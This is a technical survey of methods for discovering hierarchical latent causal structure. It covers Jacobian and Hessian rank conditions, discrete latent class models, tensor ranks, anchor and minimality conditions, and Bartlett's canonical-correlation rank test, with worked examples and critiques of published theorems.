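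Let x and y be two groups of observed variables, and let f(x) = E[y|x] be the expected value of y given x. Each entry of the Jacobian of f is the rate at which one of these expected values changes with one variable in x. In the original linear running example with Gaussian noise, the expected values of X7 and X10 given X1 and X4 are both 0.341·X1 + 0.341·X4. All four entries are 0.341, so the rank is 1, and a single latent variable, G, separates the two pairs.

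The argument for nonlinear functions uses the chain rule. Suppose k latent variables z separate x from y, and k numbers g(x) contain all the information in x about z. Then the expected value of y depends on x only through g(x), so E[y|x] = h(g(x)) for some function h. The Jacobian of E[y|x] with respect to x is the product of the Jacobians of h and g, and its rank is at most k because g has k outputs. Under a faithfulness assumption, the rank is exactly k whenever x and y each have more than k variables.

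The rank of the Jacobian correctly counts the latent variables in some nonlinear cases where the rank of the covariance matrix does not. Let each observed variable be exp(c·G + Gaussian noise), with c = 1 for one variable in each pair and c = 2 for the other. Apart from a scale factor for each variable, the matrix of covariances between the pairs has rows (1.72, 6.39) and (6.39, 53.6). Its rank is 2, although G is the only latent variable linking the pairs. The Jacobian has rank 1, because all the information the first pair carries about G is in one weighted sum of the pair's logarithms.

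The assumption that the summary g(x) exists is strong. In the earlier example, L1 and L3 equal G plus noise, while L2 and L4 equal G² − 1 plus noise. A high X1 is evidence that G is high, whereas a high X4 is evidence that G is far from zero in either direction. If the noise is Gaussian, no single number contains both kinds of information. The Jacobian then has rank 2, as the covariance block does, which gives the wrong number of latent variables. Prashant and colleagues speculate that their differentiability condition, which includes this assumption, may be unnecessary, but in this example their link between rank and graph fails without it.

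The proof builds the graph from these ranks, starting with pure children of the same parent. {X1, X2, X3} is such a group because each of its nonempty subsets has rank 1 against all the other observed variables. To identify the parents of a variable that has several, the proof combines it with one pure child of each candidate parent. If L1 and L2 both caused a variable W, adding W to {X1, X4} would leave the rank at 2, but adding it to {X1, X7} would raise the rank from 2 to 3. This pattern would identify L1 and L2 as W's parents. The proof then uses observed descendants in place of the latent variables and repeats these steps at the next level.

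Every latent variable again needs two pure children. The other structural condition is that all the observed descendants of a latent variable are the same number of arrows away from it. This condition puts the graph in strict layers and fixes the direction of edges whose direction cannot be determined from the data alone. In the running example, every observed variable is two arrows below G. If L1 were at the top instead, X1 would be one arrow below it and X4 three, so the condition excludes that graph. It excludes the graphs with L2, L3 or L4 at the top for the same reason.

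The theorem's layer condition excludes the graph that required delayed updates. L5 would violate the condition because X4 is one arrow below L2, while X13 is two arrows below it.

### Learning the graph by gradient descent

The practical method of Prashant and colleagues trains a variational autoencoder instead of computing these ranks. An encoder network infers the hidden noise terms from each case, and a decoder network reconstructs the case from them. The decoder starts with the noise at the top and computes each layer from the one above. A table M of numbers between 0 and 1 controls which arrows the decoder can use.

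Because these numbers can change gradually, training can adjust the arrows and the functions together. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, independent noise terms and few arrows. It also penalises any latent variable in use that has fewer than two pure children. To count them, the method sums

M(i,k) · ∏ (1 − M(j,k)), with the product over all j other than i,

over every possible child k. When the entries are all 0 or 1, a term equals 1 exactly when i is the only parent of k. A latent variable can also lose all its arrows, so the method learns how many latent variables it needs.

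The training problem is not convex, so training can settle on a solution that is not the best one. To reduce this risk, Prashant and colleagues run training ten times and keep the result with the lowest loss. Their theorem shows what can be recovered from the exact distribution, but it does not guarantee that training will recover it.

In simulations on four small graphs, the learned graph differed from the true one by about one arrow on average. The average error was 4.3 to 7.7 arrows for Kong and colleagues' algorithm and 4.5 to 6.0 for the rank method of Huang and colleagues. On ten random graphs with 7 to 13 variables, the average error was 1.0 for the new method, 4.6 for Kong and colleagues' algorithm and 5.5 for the rank method. These differences are large, but the comparison favours the new method because all the true graphs had the strict layers that this method builds into M. The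 data also had separate noise in every variable and nonlinear functions, which violate the other two methods' assumptions.

For images of handwritten digits, the method learned a graph with 62 latent variables. There is no true graph to compare it with, so Prashant and colleagues tested whether its latent variables helped to recognise coloured zeros and ones. During training, colour predicted the digit 90% of the time. When they reversed the colours, a simple classifier using the latent variables was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary autoencoder. When every digit was blue, accuracy fell to 75.3%, slightly below the 76.6% of another graph-based autoencoder. Latent variables can be useful for classification even if the arrows between them are wrong, so these results provide little evidence about whether the graph is correct.

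### Counting them with a Hessian

The 2026 preprint *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* replaces the summary g(x) with a condition on the noise and the functions that produce the observed variables. It defines the cross-Hessian, H, as the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, each taken with respect to one variable in observed group A and one in observed group B.

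The derivation uses the score of each group, which is the rate at which the log-density of its values, given the latent variables Z, changes as those values change. If Z separates A from B, then H equals the covariance of the two groups' scores, given the observed values. Suppose each score is also an affine function of Z, meaning a constant plus multiples of its coordinates, where the constant and the multiples may depend on the observed values. Then

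H = V_A · Cov(Z | A, B) · V_Bᵀ,

where V_A and V_B contain the multiples. If Z has d coordinates, the middle matrix is d by d, so the rank of H is at most d. This resembles the factorisation of a linear covariance block, except that the matrices can change from one observed value to another.

The condition restricts only the score, so nonlinear measurements can satisfy it. The exponential variables above satisfy it, and their cross-Hessian has rank 1. The example with G² violates it because the score of X4 contains G². If the noise is Gaussian, the cross-Hessian in that example has rank 2. The preprint also bounds the error in H that results when the scores are only approximately affine. This bound is smaller when the scores curve less or when the observed values determine Z more precisely.

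For the rank to equal d, V_A and V_B must have full column rank, so that each group responds to every direction of Z. Cov(Z | A, B) must also be positive definite, so some uncertainty about Z remains in every direction. If A and B together contain all the observed variables, this second condition contradicts Kong and colleagues' assumption that the observed variables determine Z exactly. The two theorems therefore apply to different data, and neither generalizes the other.

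The researchers estimate the density by placing a smooth bump at each data point and adding up the bumps. They compute H at several points, use resampling to decide which singular values count as zero, and take the most common rank. Each test of whether two latent variables are independent given q others needs 2(q + 1) observed variables, and these density estimates become less reliable as that number grows.

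Their complete procedure first uses the new rank in FOFC to find clusters, then uses it in a PC-style search for edges between the clusters' latent variables. The final theorem guarantees recovery of the Markov equivalence class only if the clusters are already correct. In simulations with five choices of nonlinear function, the procedure's average F1 score was 0.97, compared with 0.44 for the method of Prashant and colleagues and 0.26 for that of Kong and colleagues. The F1 score combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found.

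But every latent variable in these simulations had observed children of its own. An arrow between two such variables breaks the equal-distance condition, so Prashant and colleagues' method could not have represented the true graphs. The new procedure has the opposite limitation and, like the original FOFC, could not find G.

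## Hierarchies of discrete latent variables

The nonlinear methods still need assumptions about functions, such as smoothness or scores of a particular form. These assumptions are unnecessary when a latent variable has only a few states. If L is either 0 or 1, its effect on X1 consists of two distributions, one for each state of L, and a small table of probabilities can describe any such effect.

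Having few states also restricts the observed data. Suppose L has r states with probabilities π1 to πr, and X1, X2 and X3 are independent given L. Then

P(X1 = u, X2 = v, X3 = w) = sum over i of πi · P(X1 = u | L = i) · P(X2 = v | L = i) · P(X3 = w | L = i).

Statisticians call this a latent class model. The observed table is a sum of r terms, each a product of separate probabilities for the three variables. L is identifiable if only one set of terms adds up to the table, ignoring order.

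### Two children and three

A model with a binary latent variable L and two binary children, X1 and X2, has five parameters: the probability that L is 1, and each child's probability of being 1 in either state of L. The joint probability table of X1 and X2 has four cells that add to 1, so it contains only three free numbers, and different parameters can produce the same table. For example, let L be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let each child copy L with probability 0.9. The children then agree in 82% of cases. If X1 always copies L and X2 copies it with probability 0.82, the table is the same.

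With a third binary child, there are seven parameters and seven free cells. Equal numbers do not guarantee a unique solution, but here we can find it directly. Let π be the probability that L is 1, and let dj be the difference that L makes to the probability that Xj is 1. Let Cjk be the covariance of Xj and Xk, and let T be the average product of all three variables' deviations from their means. Then

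Cjk = π(1 − π)·dj·dk and T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)·d1·d2·d3.

The differences cancel in the ratio T²/(C12·C13·C23), which equals (1 − 2π)²/(π(1 − π)). If π is 0.3 and every difference is 0.8, each covariance is 0.134, T is 0.043 and the ratio is 0.762. Solving for π gives 0.3 or 0.7, which describe the same model with the names of the two states swapped. The other parameters then follow from the covariances and means.

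Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend this to more states using a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. For each child, we write a matrix whose rows are the child's distributions in the r states of L. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks satisfy

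I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2,

the joint table determines all the parameters up to relabelling of the states. Three binary children of a binary variable just satisfy this, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 2·2 + 2. If X3 has the same distribution in both states, its rank drops to 1 and the condition fails, as it should, since X3 then contains no information about L.

More than three variables can be combined into three groups. For example, five binary variables can form two pairs with four joint states each and a single variable with two states. If L has four states, the condition holds for almost all parameter values, because 4 + 4 + 2 = 2·4 + 2. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary variables are enough when L has r states, where the brackets mean rounding up.

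A model can have fewer parameters than the table has free cells and still not be identifiable. A model with one three-state latent variable and four binary children has 14 parameters, and the table has 15 free cells. But the tables this model can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same table. The theorems also assume that the researcher already knows r.

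### Trees of latent classes

The same grouping works for a hierarchy whose graph is known. In a version of the running example where all 17 variables are binary, the groups {X1, X2, X3}, {X4, X5, X6} and {X7, ..., X12} are independent given G. Kruskal's theorem therefore recovers the probabilities of G's two states and the distribution of each group in each state. Within one state of G, X1, X2 and X3 are children of L1 and independent given L1, so applying the theorem again recovers the parameters of L1.

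Hierarchical latent class models, from Nevin Zhang's *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis* (2004), are trees whose leaves are observed discrete variables and whose other nodes are all latent discrete variables. The structure of the tree is learned from data.

Such models need a limit on the number of states, because extra states can leave the observed distribution unchanged. A latent variable never needs more states than the product of its neighbours' numbers of states, divided by the largest of those numbers. With that many states, it can have one state for every combination of values of all its neighbours except the one with the most states. Each state then fixes those neighbours' values, so all the neighbours are independent given the latent variable, whatever their joint distribution. L1 has four binary neighbours, so it never needs more than 16/2 = 8 states. A latent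 variable with only two neighbours, at least one of them latent, must have fewer states than this limit, because otherwise it could be removed.

The data determine at most the tree without its arrows, so the position of the root remains unknown. By Bayes' rule, P(G)·P(L1 | G) = P(L1)·P(G | L1), so the arrow between G and L1 can point either way without changing any probability. Non-Gaussian noise could settle the direction in the linear case, but here reversing the arrow only requires a different probability table, and the model allows every such table.

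### Discrete concepts behind images

The observed variables so far have been discrete, but images are practically continuous. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an image as x = g(d, c), where d contains discrete concepts, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and c contains continuous attributes, such as size and lighting. Higher-level discrete concepts, such as the breed, affect the image only through d.

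The first step is to separate d from c. Kong and colleagues assume that g is invertible and continuous in c, and that the possible values of c form one connected set. Each joint state of d then produces one connected region of possible images, and no two regions touch. If x = 3d + c, with d equal to 0 or 1 and c between 0 and 1, then x lies between 0 and 1 when d = 0 and between 3 and 4 when d = 1. The gap between these intervals separates the two states, so d can be recovered from x. If c could be as large as 4, a value of x = 3.5 could come from either state, and g would not be invertible.

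With unlimited data, a gap of any width between the regions is enough, but real images may not have gaps. If a concept has the states "eyes open" and "eyes closed", pictures of half-closed eyes connect the regions for the two states.

The regions identify only the joint state of d. To split this state into separate concepts, Kong and colleagues use a theorem by Bohdan Kivva and others, from *Learning Latent Causal Graphs via Mixture Oracles* (2021). The theorem assumes a mixture oracle, which is a hypothetical procedure that takes a distribution and returns the number of components it mixes, their weights and their distributions. The regions provide such an oracle.

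The number of components in each observed variable's distribution can reveal which latent variables it depends on. Suppose d1 and d2 are binary, x1 depends on d1, x2 on d2, and x3 on both. Then x1 and x2 have two components each, but x3 has four, which suggests that it has two binary parents.

The theorem also requires that no concept's observed children form a subset of another's. Without x1, the children of d1 would be a subset of those of d2. We could then replace d1 with a variable that indicates whether d1 and d2 are equal. Since x2 would still depend only on d2 and x3 on both latent variables, we could not distinguish the two descriptions from the data. With x1 present, the replacement fails because x1 would have two parents.

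Another condition is that every combination of latent states has positive probability. This rules out strict categories, since "dog" never occurs without "animal".

### Matrix ranks that count states

Once the lowest concepts are known, they serve as observed variables for finding the graph above them. Kong and colleagues use Dong and colleagues' search, but replace the covariance block with a table of joint probabilities. Suppose X1 to X12 in the binary running example are the lowest concepts. The table for {X1, X4} against {X7, X10} has four rows and four columns, one for each joint state of a pair. G separates the pairs, so the table is a sum of two product terms, one for each state of G, and has rank 2. The table for {X1, X4} against {X2, X7} has rank 4, because separating those pairs takes both L1 and G, which have four joint states. The corresponding covariance blocks had ranks 1 and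 2, because the rank of a covariance block depends on the number of separating variables rather than the number of their states.

The non-negative rank is the smallest number of product terms when all entries in the factors must be non-negative. The theorem states that this rank equals the smallest number of joint states among all sets of variables that t-separate the two groups.

This is not quite true as stated. Suppose L has three equally likely states and is the only parent of X1 and X2, which each have three values. Suppose also that X1's distribution in the third state of L is the average of its distributions in the first two. The third product term can then be divided between the other two, so the table has rank 2, although every separating set has at least three states. The stated conditions allow this case because the three distributions are different and no extra independence arises.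 The theorem needs a further assumption to exclude such linear dependences.

The graph conditions resemble those for linear models but depend on the number of states. The pure children of a binary latent variable must have at least three joint states, and so must its other neighbours, so two binary variables in each group are enough. As in the linear case, triangles with latent variables are forbidden, and a similar condition applies to colliders. Under these conditions, the Markov equivalence class of the graph can be recovered, after merging levels that cannot be detected from the ranks.

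The proof reuses the linear theorem by treating each state as a separate variable. The split graph therefore has one node per state, so the number of nodes for several variables is the sum of their state counts, while the number of joint states is the product. Three binary variables, for example, have six nodes but eight joint states. Kong and colleagues do not address this difference in the proof, so the guarantee is less secure for graphs in which several latent variables together separate two groups.

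In simulations, they tested the complete procedure on nine graphs with continuous data and binary latent variables. Its average F1 score per graph ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for the method of Kivva and others, which cannot represent higher-level latent variables. On seven further graphs, they gave the lowest-level concepts directly to both their own discrete search and Dong and colleagues' linear method. The discrete search scored 0.73 to 1.00, and the linear method scored 0 to 0.63.

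These results are better evidence for the search than for the first step. Kong and colleagues cut off the tails of each component when they created the continuous data, which made the regions easier to separate than they would be in photographs. They also computed ordinary matrix ranks because non-negative ranks can take a lot of computation.

### Diffusion models as concept hierarchies

Kong and colleagues also use their model to interpret latent diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They propose that the network's internal representation captures high-level concepts when the noise is heavy and lower-level ones when it is light, because heavy noise destroys details such as the texture of sand but may leave a beach recognisable.

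They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 steps per image, by adding words to the prompt partway through. A dog appeared in the image only if "dog" was in the prompt from the start, whereas "wide eyes" still took effect when added at step 5, so they concluded that "dog" is the higher concept. To find causal links, they changed the dog in a prompt about a dog and a tree. The eyes in the image changed considerably but the branches did not, so they drew an arrow from "dog" to "eyes" and none from "dog" to "branch".

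A simpler explanation for the timing is that the model may settle large shapes, such as a dog, before small ones, such as its eyes. The test for causal links is also weak. The prompt described the eyes as the dog's, and one comparison changed "a dog" to "a big dog", which would have bigger eyes whatever the model's internal structure. Kong and colleagues say that their theorems do not guarantee anything about diffusion models. An overlapping group of researchers later proposed a model with the causal direction reversed, in which abstract concepts are effects of their parts.

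### Ranks of larger tables

The ranks above come from two-way tables, but Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions*, use tables with one dimension per observed variable. The tensor rank of such a table is the smallest number of product terms that add up to it. They prove that this rank equals the smallest number of joint states among the sets of variables that d-separate every pair of the observed variables. Their assumptions include full rank, which excludes the averaging example above.

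Suppose the latent variables in the running example are still binary, but each X has three values. The table of X1, X2, X3 and X4 has rank 2, because L1 separates every pair of them. The table of X1, X2, X4 and X7 has rank 4, because separating X1 from X2 requires L1 and separating the other pairs requires a second latent variable. As with tetrads, {X1, X2, X3} is a cluster because its table still has rank 2 whichever fourth variable is added.

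The method can also use ranks to test whether two latent variables are independent given two others. It takes one child of each of the first two and two children of each of the others. If every latent variable has r states and the independence holds, the six-dimensional table of these children's joint probabilities has rank r². With four values per observed variable, the table has 4,096 cells, so a sample of 5,000 averages little more than one case per cell.

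Chen and colleagues ran simulations with four latent variables, each with three states and three observed children. Their method missed 25% of the latent variables with 5,000 cases and 8% with 50,000. A method based on Bayesian Pyramids, which Yuqi Gu and David Dunson introduced in 2023, missed 30% and 20% at the same sample sizes. But Bayesian Pyramids assume binary latent variables, and these had three states.

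Chen and colleagues' main theorem requires every latent variable to have three observed pure children, which excludes G. The table compares this requirement with those of the other methods.

| Method | Observed data | Links among latent variables | Can it find G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical latent class models | Discrete | A tree | Yes, but not that it is the root |
| Mixture oracles | Discrete or continuous | Any acyclic graph | No |
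| Bayesian Pyramids | Discrete | Binary variables in levels, with arrows between adjacent levels | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Discrete | Any acyclic graph | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Continuous | Acyclic, without triangles | Yes, but not that it is the root |

Bayesian Pyramids can identify the root because the levels fix the direction of every arrow in advance. They also require at least three pure children for each latent variable, so each level can have at most a third as many variables as the level below. Seunghyun Lee and Yuqi Gu's deep discrete encoders (2025) keep the binary levels but also allow other kinds of observed data, including continuous measurements and counts.

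*On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) uses a less restrictive pattern of links. In part of its proof, the first observed variable has a single latent parent, and each later one has one new latent parent and may also depend on those already identified. The later variables therefore do not have to be pure children.

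## What the pure-child, minimality and anchor conditions rule out

The theorems differ most visibly in how many children they require. In *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, Huang and colleagues compare their requirement with earlier ones, including a matrix-decomposition method by Anandkumar and others (2013) that needs 3k observed children for k latent variables. The table adds latent trees and some later theorems, including Lee and Gu's theorem for binary latent variables in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*.

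| Method | Children needed for k latent variables | Can these be latent? | Several latent parents for an observed variable? | Several paths between latent variables? | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent trees | 3 neighbours each | Yes | No | No | Tree without arrows |
| Silva and colleagues (tetrads) | 3 pure each | No | No | Yes | Clusters, and the latent graph up to Markov equivalence |
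| Anandkumar and others | 3k | Only in layered graphs | Yes | Yes | Links among latent variables |
| Xie and colleagues, 2020 (GIN) | 2k pure | No | Yes | Yes | Clusters and their causal order |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | 2 pure each, plus a third neighbour | Yes | No | Yes | Whole graph with directions |
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | k+1 pure, plus k+1 other neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simplified graph up to Markov equivalence |
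| Kong and colleagues, 2023 | 2 pure each | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no directed path between siblings | Graph, and values block-wise |
| Prashant and colleagues, 2025 | 2 pure each | Yes | Yes | Yes, in strict layers | Graph |
| Lee and Gu, 2025 | 3 each, but as few as 2 pure in the whole graph | No | Yes | Yes | Latent graph up to Markov equivalence, and all probabilities |

A smaller number in the second column doesn't make a theorem less demanding overall. Suppose G in the running example had only two children, L1 and L2. Replacing G with an arrow from L1 to L2 with coefficient 0.64 would give the same covariances, so with Gaussian noise no amount of data could reveal G. Kong and colleagues require only two pure children, but they still exclude this model because G and all the noise terms can't be recovered exactly from its six noisy measurements.

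### Three ways to lose a latent variable

Two latent variables with exactly the same children are the simplest failure, and giving each of them one pure child may not be enough to separate them. Let P and Q be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let

X1 = P, X2 = Q, X3 = P + Q and X4 = P − Q, each plus noise.

The variables P′ = P + Q and Q′ = P − Q are also independent, each with variance 2. If they are taken as the latent variables, X3 and X4 are the pure children, while X1 and X2 depend on both latent variables. Both descriptions have one pure child per latent variable and six arrows in total, and they fit the data equally well.

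Suppose P has a second pure child, X5 = P + noise. Then X1 and X5 have identical covariances with every other observed variable. In the description with P′ and Q′, X1 and X5 each have both P′ and Q′ as parents and depend on them in the same proportion. Rank faithfulness excludes that coincidence, so X1 can now be identified as a pure child from the data.

A latent variable with a single latent child is harder to recover. Suppose G causes M and M causes L1, with M = 0.9·G + noise and L1 = 0.889·M + noise. Substituting for M gives L1 = 0.8·G + noise, with noise variance 0.36, as in the running example. We can therefore merge M into L1 without changing the distribution of any other variable. Neither non-Gaussian noise nor nonlinear functions help, because the two noise terms can still be combined into one term and the two functions into one function.

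Lee and Gu point out that, without structural or parametric restrictions, we can remove any latent variable without observed children in a similar way. We could remove even G by drawing arrows between all six pairs among L1 to L4. The reason to keep G is that it produces all six correlations among L1 to L4 from four coefficients, which forces two independent tetrad equalities. The graph with six arrows satisfies these equalities only by coincidence, so recovering G depends on faithfulness.

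The same count explains why ranks can't distinguish G from a triangle of L1, L2 and L3 when the fourth branch is missing. Only three correlations are left, and each graph has three coefficients to produce them. Neither graph forces an equality, so assuming faithfulness doesn't rule out either one.

A researcher can look for a fourth branch, rely on non-Gaussian noise, or forbid the triangle. Kong and colleagues forbid it because L2 and L3 share the parent L1 and L2 also causes L3. *On the Parameter Identifiability of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2024) similarly requires that no child of a cover with latent variables be adjacent to the cover's neighbours. But if such a rule is the only reason to exclude the triangle, inferring G rests on the assumption rather than the data. Direct effects among three mental abilities are not obviously less plausible than a fourth ability that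 causes all three.

### Anchors and distinct neighbours

An anchor feature, or observed pure child, is an observed variable that depends on only one latent variable. "Feature" here means one coordinate of the data, not an SAE feature. The term comes from topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics. Sanjeev Arora and others (2012) assumed that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to Donoho and Stodden's 2003 work on factorising non-negative matrices.

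Moran and colleagues extend the anchor condition to neural networks. For each observed coordinate, their decoder multiplies the latent variables by a separate set of weights, then computes the coordinate from the results. A weight of zero removes a latent variable from that coordinate's computation. They prove component-wise recovery if each latent variable has at least two known anchors whose expected values are the same function of it. The latent variables may be correlated.

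If the anchors are unknown, the researcher has to find them from the covariances, which takes further assumptions. The same-function condition makes this possible because two anchors with the same function have the same covariance with each of the other coordinates, even if that function is nonlinear. If one anchor were z and the other z², their covariances with the rest of the data could differ completely.

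In one simulation, Moran and colleagues generated 1,000 samples, each with seven coordinates, from two latent variables with correlation 0.6. They gave their model five latent variables, and it correctly switched off three. An ordinary autoencoder of the same type recovered one of the two true variables fairly well but not the other. The anchors in this test included z and 2z, which are the same function only after rescaling. Moran and colleagues also note that fixed weights make sense for genes or words, which mean the same thing in every sample, but not for pixels.

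A latent variable can be distinctive without any pure child. Suppose A and B cause X1, A and C cause X2, and B and C cause X3. X1 and X2 have only A as a common parent, X1 and X3 have only B, and X2 and X3 have only C. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, require just this: some set of each variable's children must have that variable as their only common parent. A pure child meets the requirement by itself. Their proof first recovers blocks such as {A, B} and {A, C}, then takes the overlap. It also needs the data to determine the latent variables, and needs the children to affect their parents' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. (Their causal arrows run from concrete concepts to abstract ones, so the "parents" are the concrete ones.)

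This requirement, applied to all latent variables, is equivalent to the subset condition that Pearl and Verma proposed in 1992, which the theorem on mixture oracles also uses. The subset condition requires that no latent variable's children are a subset of another's. The two are equivalent because adding children to a set can only shrink its list of common parents, so it is enough to check all of a latent variable A's children at once. Those children share another parent B exactly when they are a subset of B's children.

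Lee and Gu give an example in which a hidden variable has no pure children, meaning no observed variable depends on it alone. Two independent binary variables, H1 and H2, each equal 1 with probability 0.4. H1 affects every observed variable, and H2 affects half of them. Swapping the two states of H2 only when H1 is 1 produces a new H2 that equals 1 with probability 0.4 when H1 is 0 and 0.6 when H1 is 1, so it depends on H1. Every child of H2 also depends on H1, so changing how the children depend on the two variables can cancel the swap and leave the observed distribution the same. The data therefore cannot show whether an arrow connects H1 and H2.

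For linear non-Gaussian models, Adams and others (2021) need a slightly stronger condition, which *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) summarises. The children of a latent variable must not be a subset of another variable's children plus that variable itself. The addition covers cases where one of the two causes the other. Let Q = P + ε, and let

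X1 = P + Q, X2 = 2P + Q and X3 = Q, each plus noise.

Substituting for Q gives X1 = 2P + ε, X2 = 3P + ε and X3 = P + ε, each plus noise. The same equations hold if P and ε are two unrelated latent variables that each cause X1, X2 and X3. Both graphs have six arrows, and they give the same distribution whatever the noise. The variable M also violates this condition, because its only child is L1.

### What "minimal" means in each theorem

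A causal graph is usually called minimal if deleting any arrow would imply an independence that the distribution violates. Kong and colleagues (2023) equate their edge-connectivity condition with minimality. Minimality is a weak assumption about the world. When A affects D along two paths whose effects cancel, faithfulness fails, but the graph is still minimal because every arrow accounts for some dependence.

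Huang and colleagues' algorithm uses minimality differently, as a rule for choosing a model. Among the graphs with the same ranks, it returns the one with the fewest latent covers. If the world contains M, the chosen graph has the wrong depth even though it fits every rank. Adams and others instead look for the model with the fewest arrows, but the example with P and Q shows that several models can tie for the fewest.

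*Beyond the Black Box* turns such a rule into an assumption by defining causal minimality as the principle that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data. For continuous concepts, Kong, Xie and colleagues use the name for the condition on common parents in the true graph. Their theorem also requires the fitted model to give each concept no more parents than its true counterpart has. Researchers don't know that number, so a penalty on links can only approximate the requirement.

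The same paper requires each discrete concept to have as few states as possible. Given the concept's parents that also have other children, each state must imply a different distribution for the rest of the text. If "birthday party" and "anniversary party" always went with the same other words, they would have to be one state. The theorem assumes that the true model meets this condition and requires the fitted model to meet it too.

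The number of latent variables depends partly on convention, because a single variable with four states can carry the same information as two binary variables with the same neighbours. *Beyond the Black Box* doesn't allow two latent variables to have the same neighbours, so it counts one variable in this case. It also imposes a maximality condition, which requires a variable to be split whenever the parts could be told apart. It describes both conditions as standard and necessary for discrete models. Lee and Gu avoid the problem by fixing the number of states at two. In Huang and colleagues' linear models, two variables with identical children still count as two.

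### Sufficient, necessary and testable conditions

Most of the conditions in the table are sufficient but not necessary. The extra neighbours that Huang and colleagues require guarantee recovery, but a graph with fewer may still be identifiable, as the three-branch example is when its noise is non-Gaussian.

Lee and Gu prove that, with binary latent variables and categorical data, identifiability requires every latent variable to have at least three observed children and the subset condition to hold. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their sufficient condition requires two separate groups of observed variables, with each group introducing the latent variables one at a time. It also requires at least one further child for each latent variable, and the subset condition. With three latent variables, this takes at least seven observed variables, whereas three pure children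 per latent variable would take nine. The reading section of the TOEFL English test meets the two-group requirement, although one of its skills, "synthesize and organize", has no pure child.

They also simulated what happens when the sufficient condition fails, using three latent and eight observed variables.

| Links to observed variables | Wrong links to observed variables, out of 24 (1,000 → 10,000 cases) | Wrong latent links, out of 3 (1,000 → 10,000 cases) |
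|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 1.90 → 1.48 | 0.57 → 0.38 |
| One latent variable has too few | 3.95 → 4.00 | 0.81 → 0.77 |
| One latent variable has too many | 4.62 → 3.01 | 1.46 → 1.66 |

Lee and Gu conclude that more data doesn't reduce the error when the condition fails. This holds for the links between latent variables, apart from a negligible drop in one case, but in the last row the error in the links to observed variables fell considerably.

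For linear non-Gaussian models, the gap between sufficient and necessary conditions is smaller. Adams and others' conditions are necessary for a unique model with the fewest arrows, and they are sufficient under an additional faithfulness assumption. Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, drop structural conditions. They give a graphical criterion for when two graphs, which may have any latent structure and contain cycles, produce the same set of observed distributions. Their algorithm recovers the graph up to that equivalence, so the result may be a class of graphs with different hierarchies.

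Data can be used to test some of these conditions, but not the most important one, that every latent variable has enough children. If the model is linear and faithful, ranks can confirm that X1, X2 and X3 are pure children of one latent variable. But latent variables with too few children, like M, may be undetectable. Checking the fitted graph doesn't solve this, because it can satisfy a condition that the true graph violates. When Lee and Gu fitted three latent skills to a test on subtracting fractions, the estimated links had the two required groups but not two pure children per skill. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weaker condition suits such tests better.

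A theorem's guarantee also depends on which rival models it covers. Once the number of latent variables is known, Lee and Gu's theorem rules out every other binary model that meets their basic assumptions, including models that violate the condition on the two groups. Many theorems in causal discovery compare only graphs that satisfy the structural conditions. Under such a theorem, G can count as identifiable in the three-branch example even though the triangle, which is left out of the comparison, fits the data equally well.

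## Rank tests on finite samples and how their errors spread

The rank theorems assume that the covariances are known exactly. In a sample, the determinant of a block whose true rank is 1 is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher needs a statistical test to judge whether it is too far from zero for the true rank to be 1.

The usual test relies on canonical correlations. For two groups of variables, the first canonical correlation is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of one group and a weighted sum of the other. The second is the highest possible correlation between a new pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The number of nonzero canonical correlations equals the rank of the covariance block. Unlike the determinant, canonical correlations don't depend on the units of measurement.

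### Bartlett's test

Suppose the groups have p and q variables, and a sample of N cases gives the canonical correlations c1 ≥ c2 ≥ ... To test whether the rank is at most r, Bartlett's test uses the statistic

−(N − (p + q + 3)/2) · sum of ln(1 − ci²) for i from r + 1 to min(p, q).

If the rank is exactly r, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom. A value too large for that distribution is evidence of a higher rank. The sum leaves out the first r correlations because a block of rank r can have r nonzero ones.

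*Tutorial 10* (Nosedal, 2015) relates two subtests of an intelligence scale (digit span and vocabulary) to age and years of education in 933 adults. The canonical correlations are about 0.65 and 0.20. For r = 0, the test statistic is 556, far above the 5% threshold of 9.49. For r = 1, the statistic uses only the second correlation and is 36, against a threshold of 3.84. The rank is therefore 2, so no single variable can account for all the dependence between the two pairs.

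Two papers on causal discovery print this test incorrectly. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* runs the sum from 1 to max(p, q). Nosedal shows that a sum over all the correlations tests whether they are all zero. In the running example, the block {X1, X4} against {X7, X10} has rank 1 and a first canonical correlation of 0.68. With 500 cases, the full sum would give a statistic of about 312, and the test would reject the true rank. The formula is probably a misprint, since a program that used it would hardly ever find a cluster.

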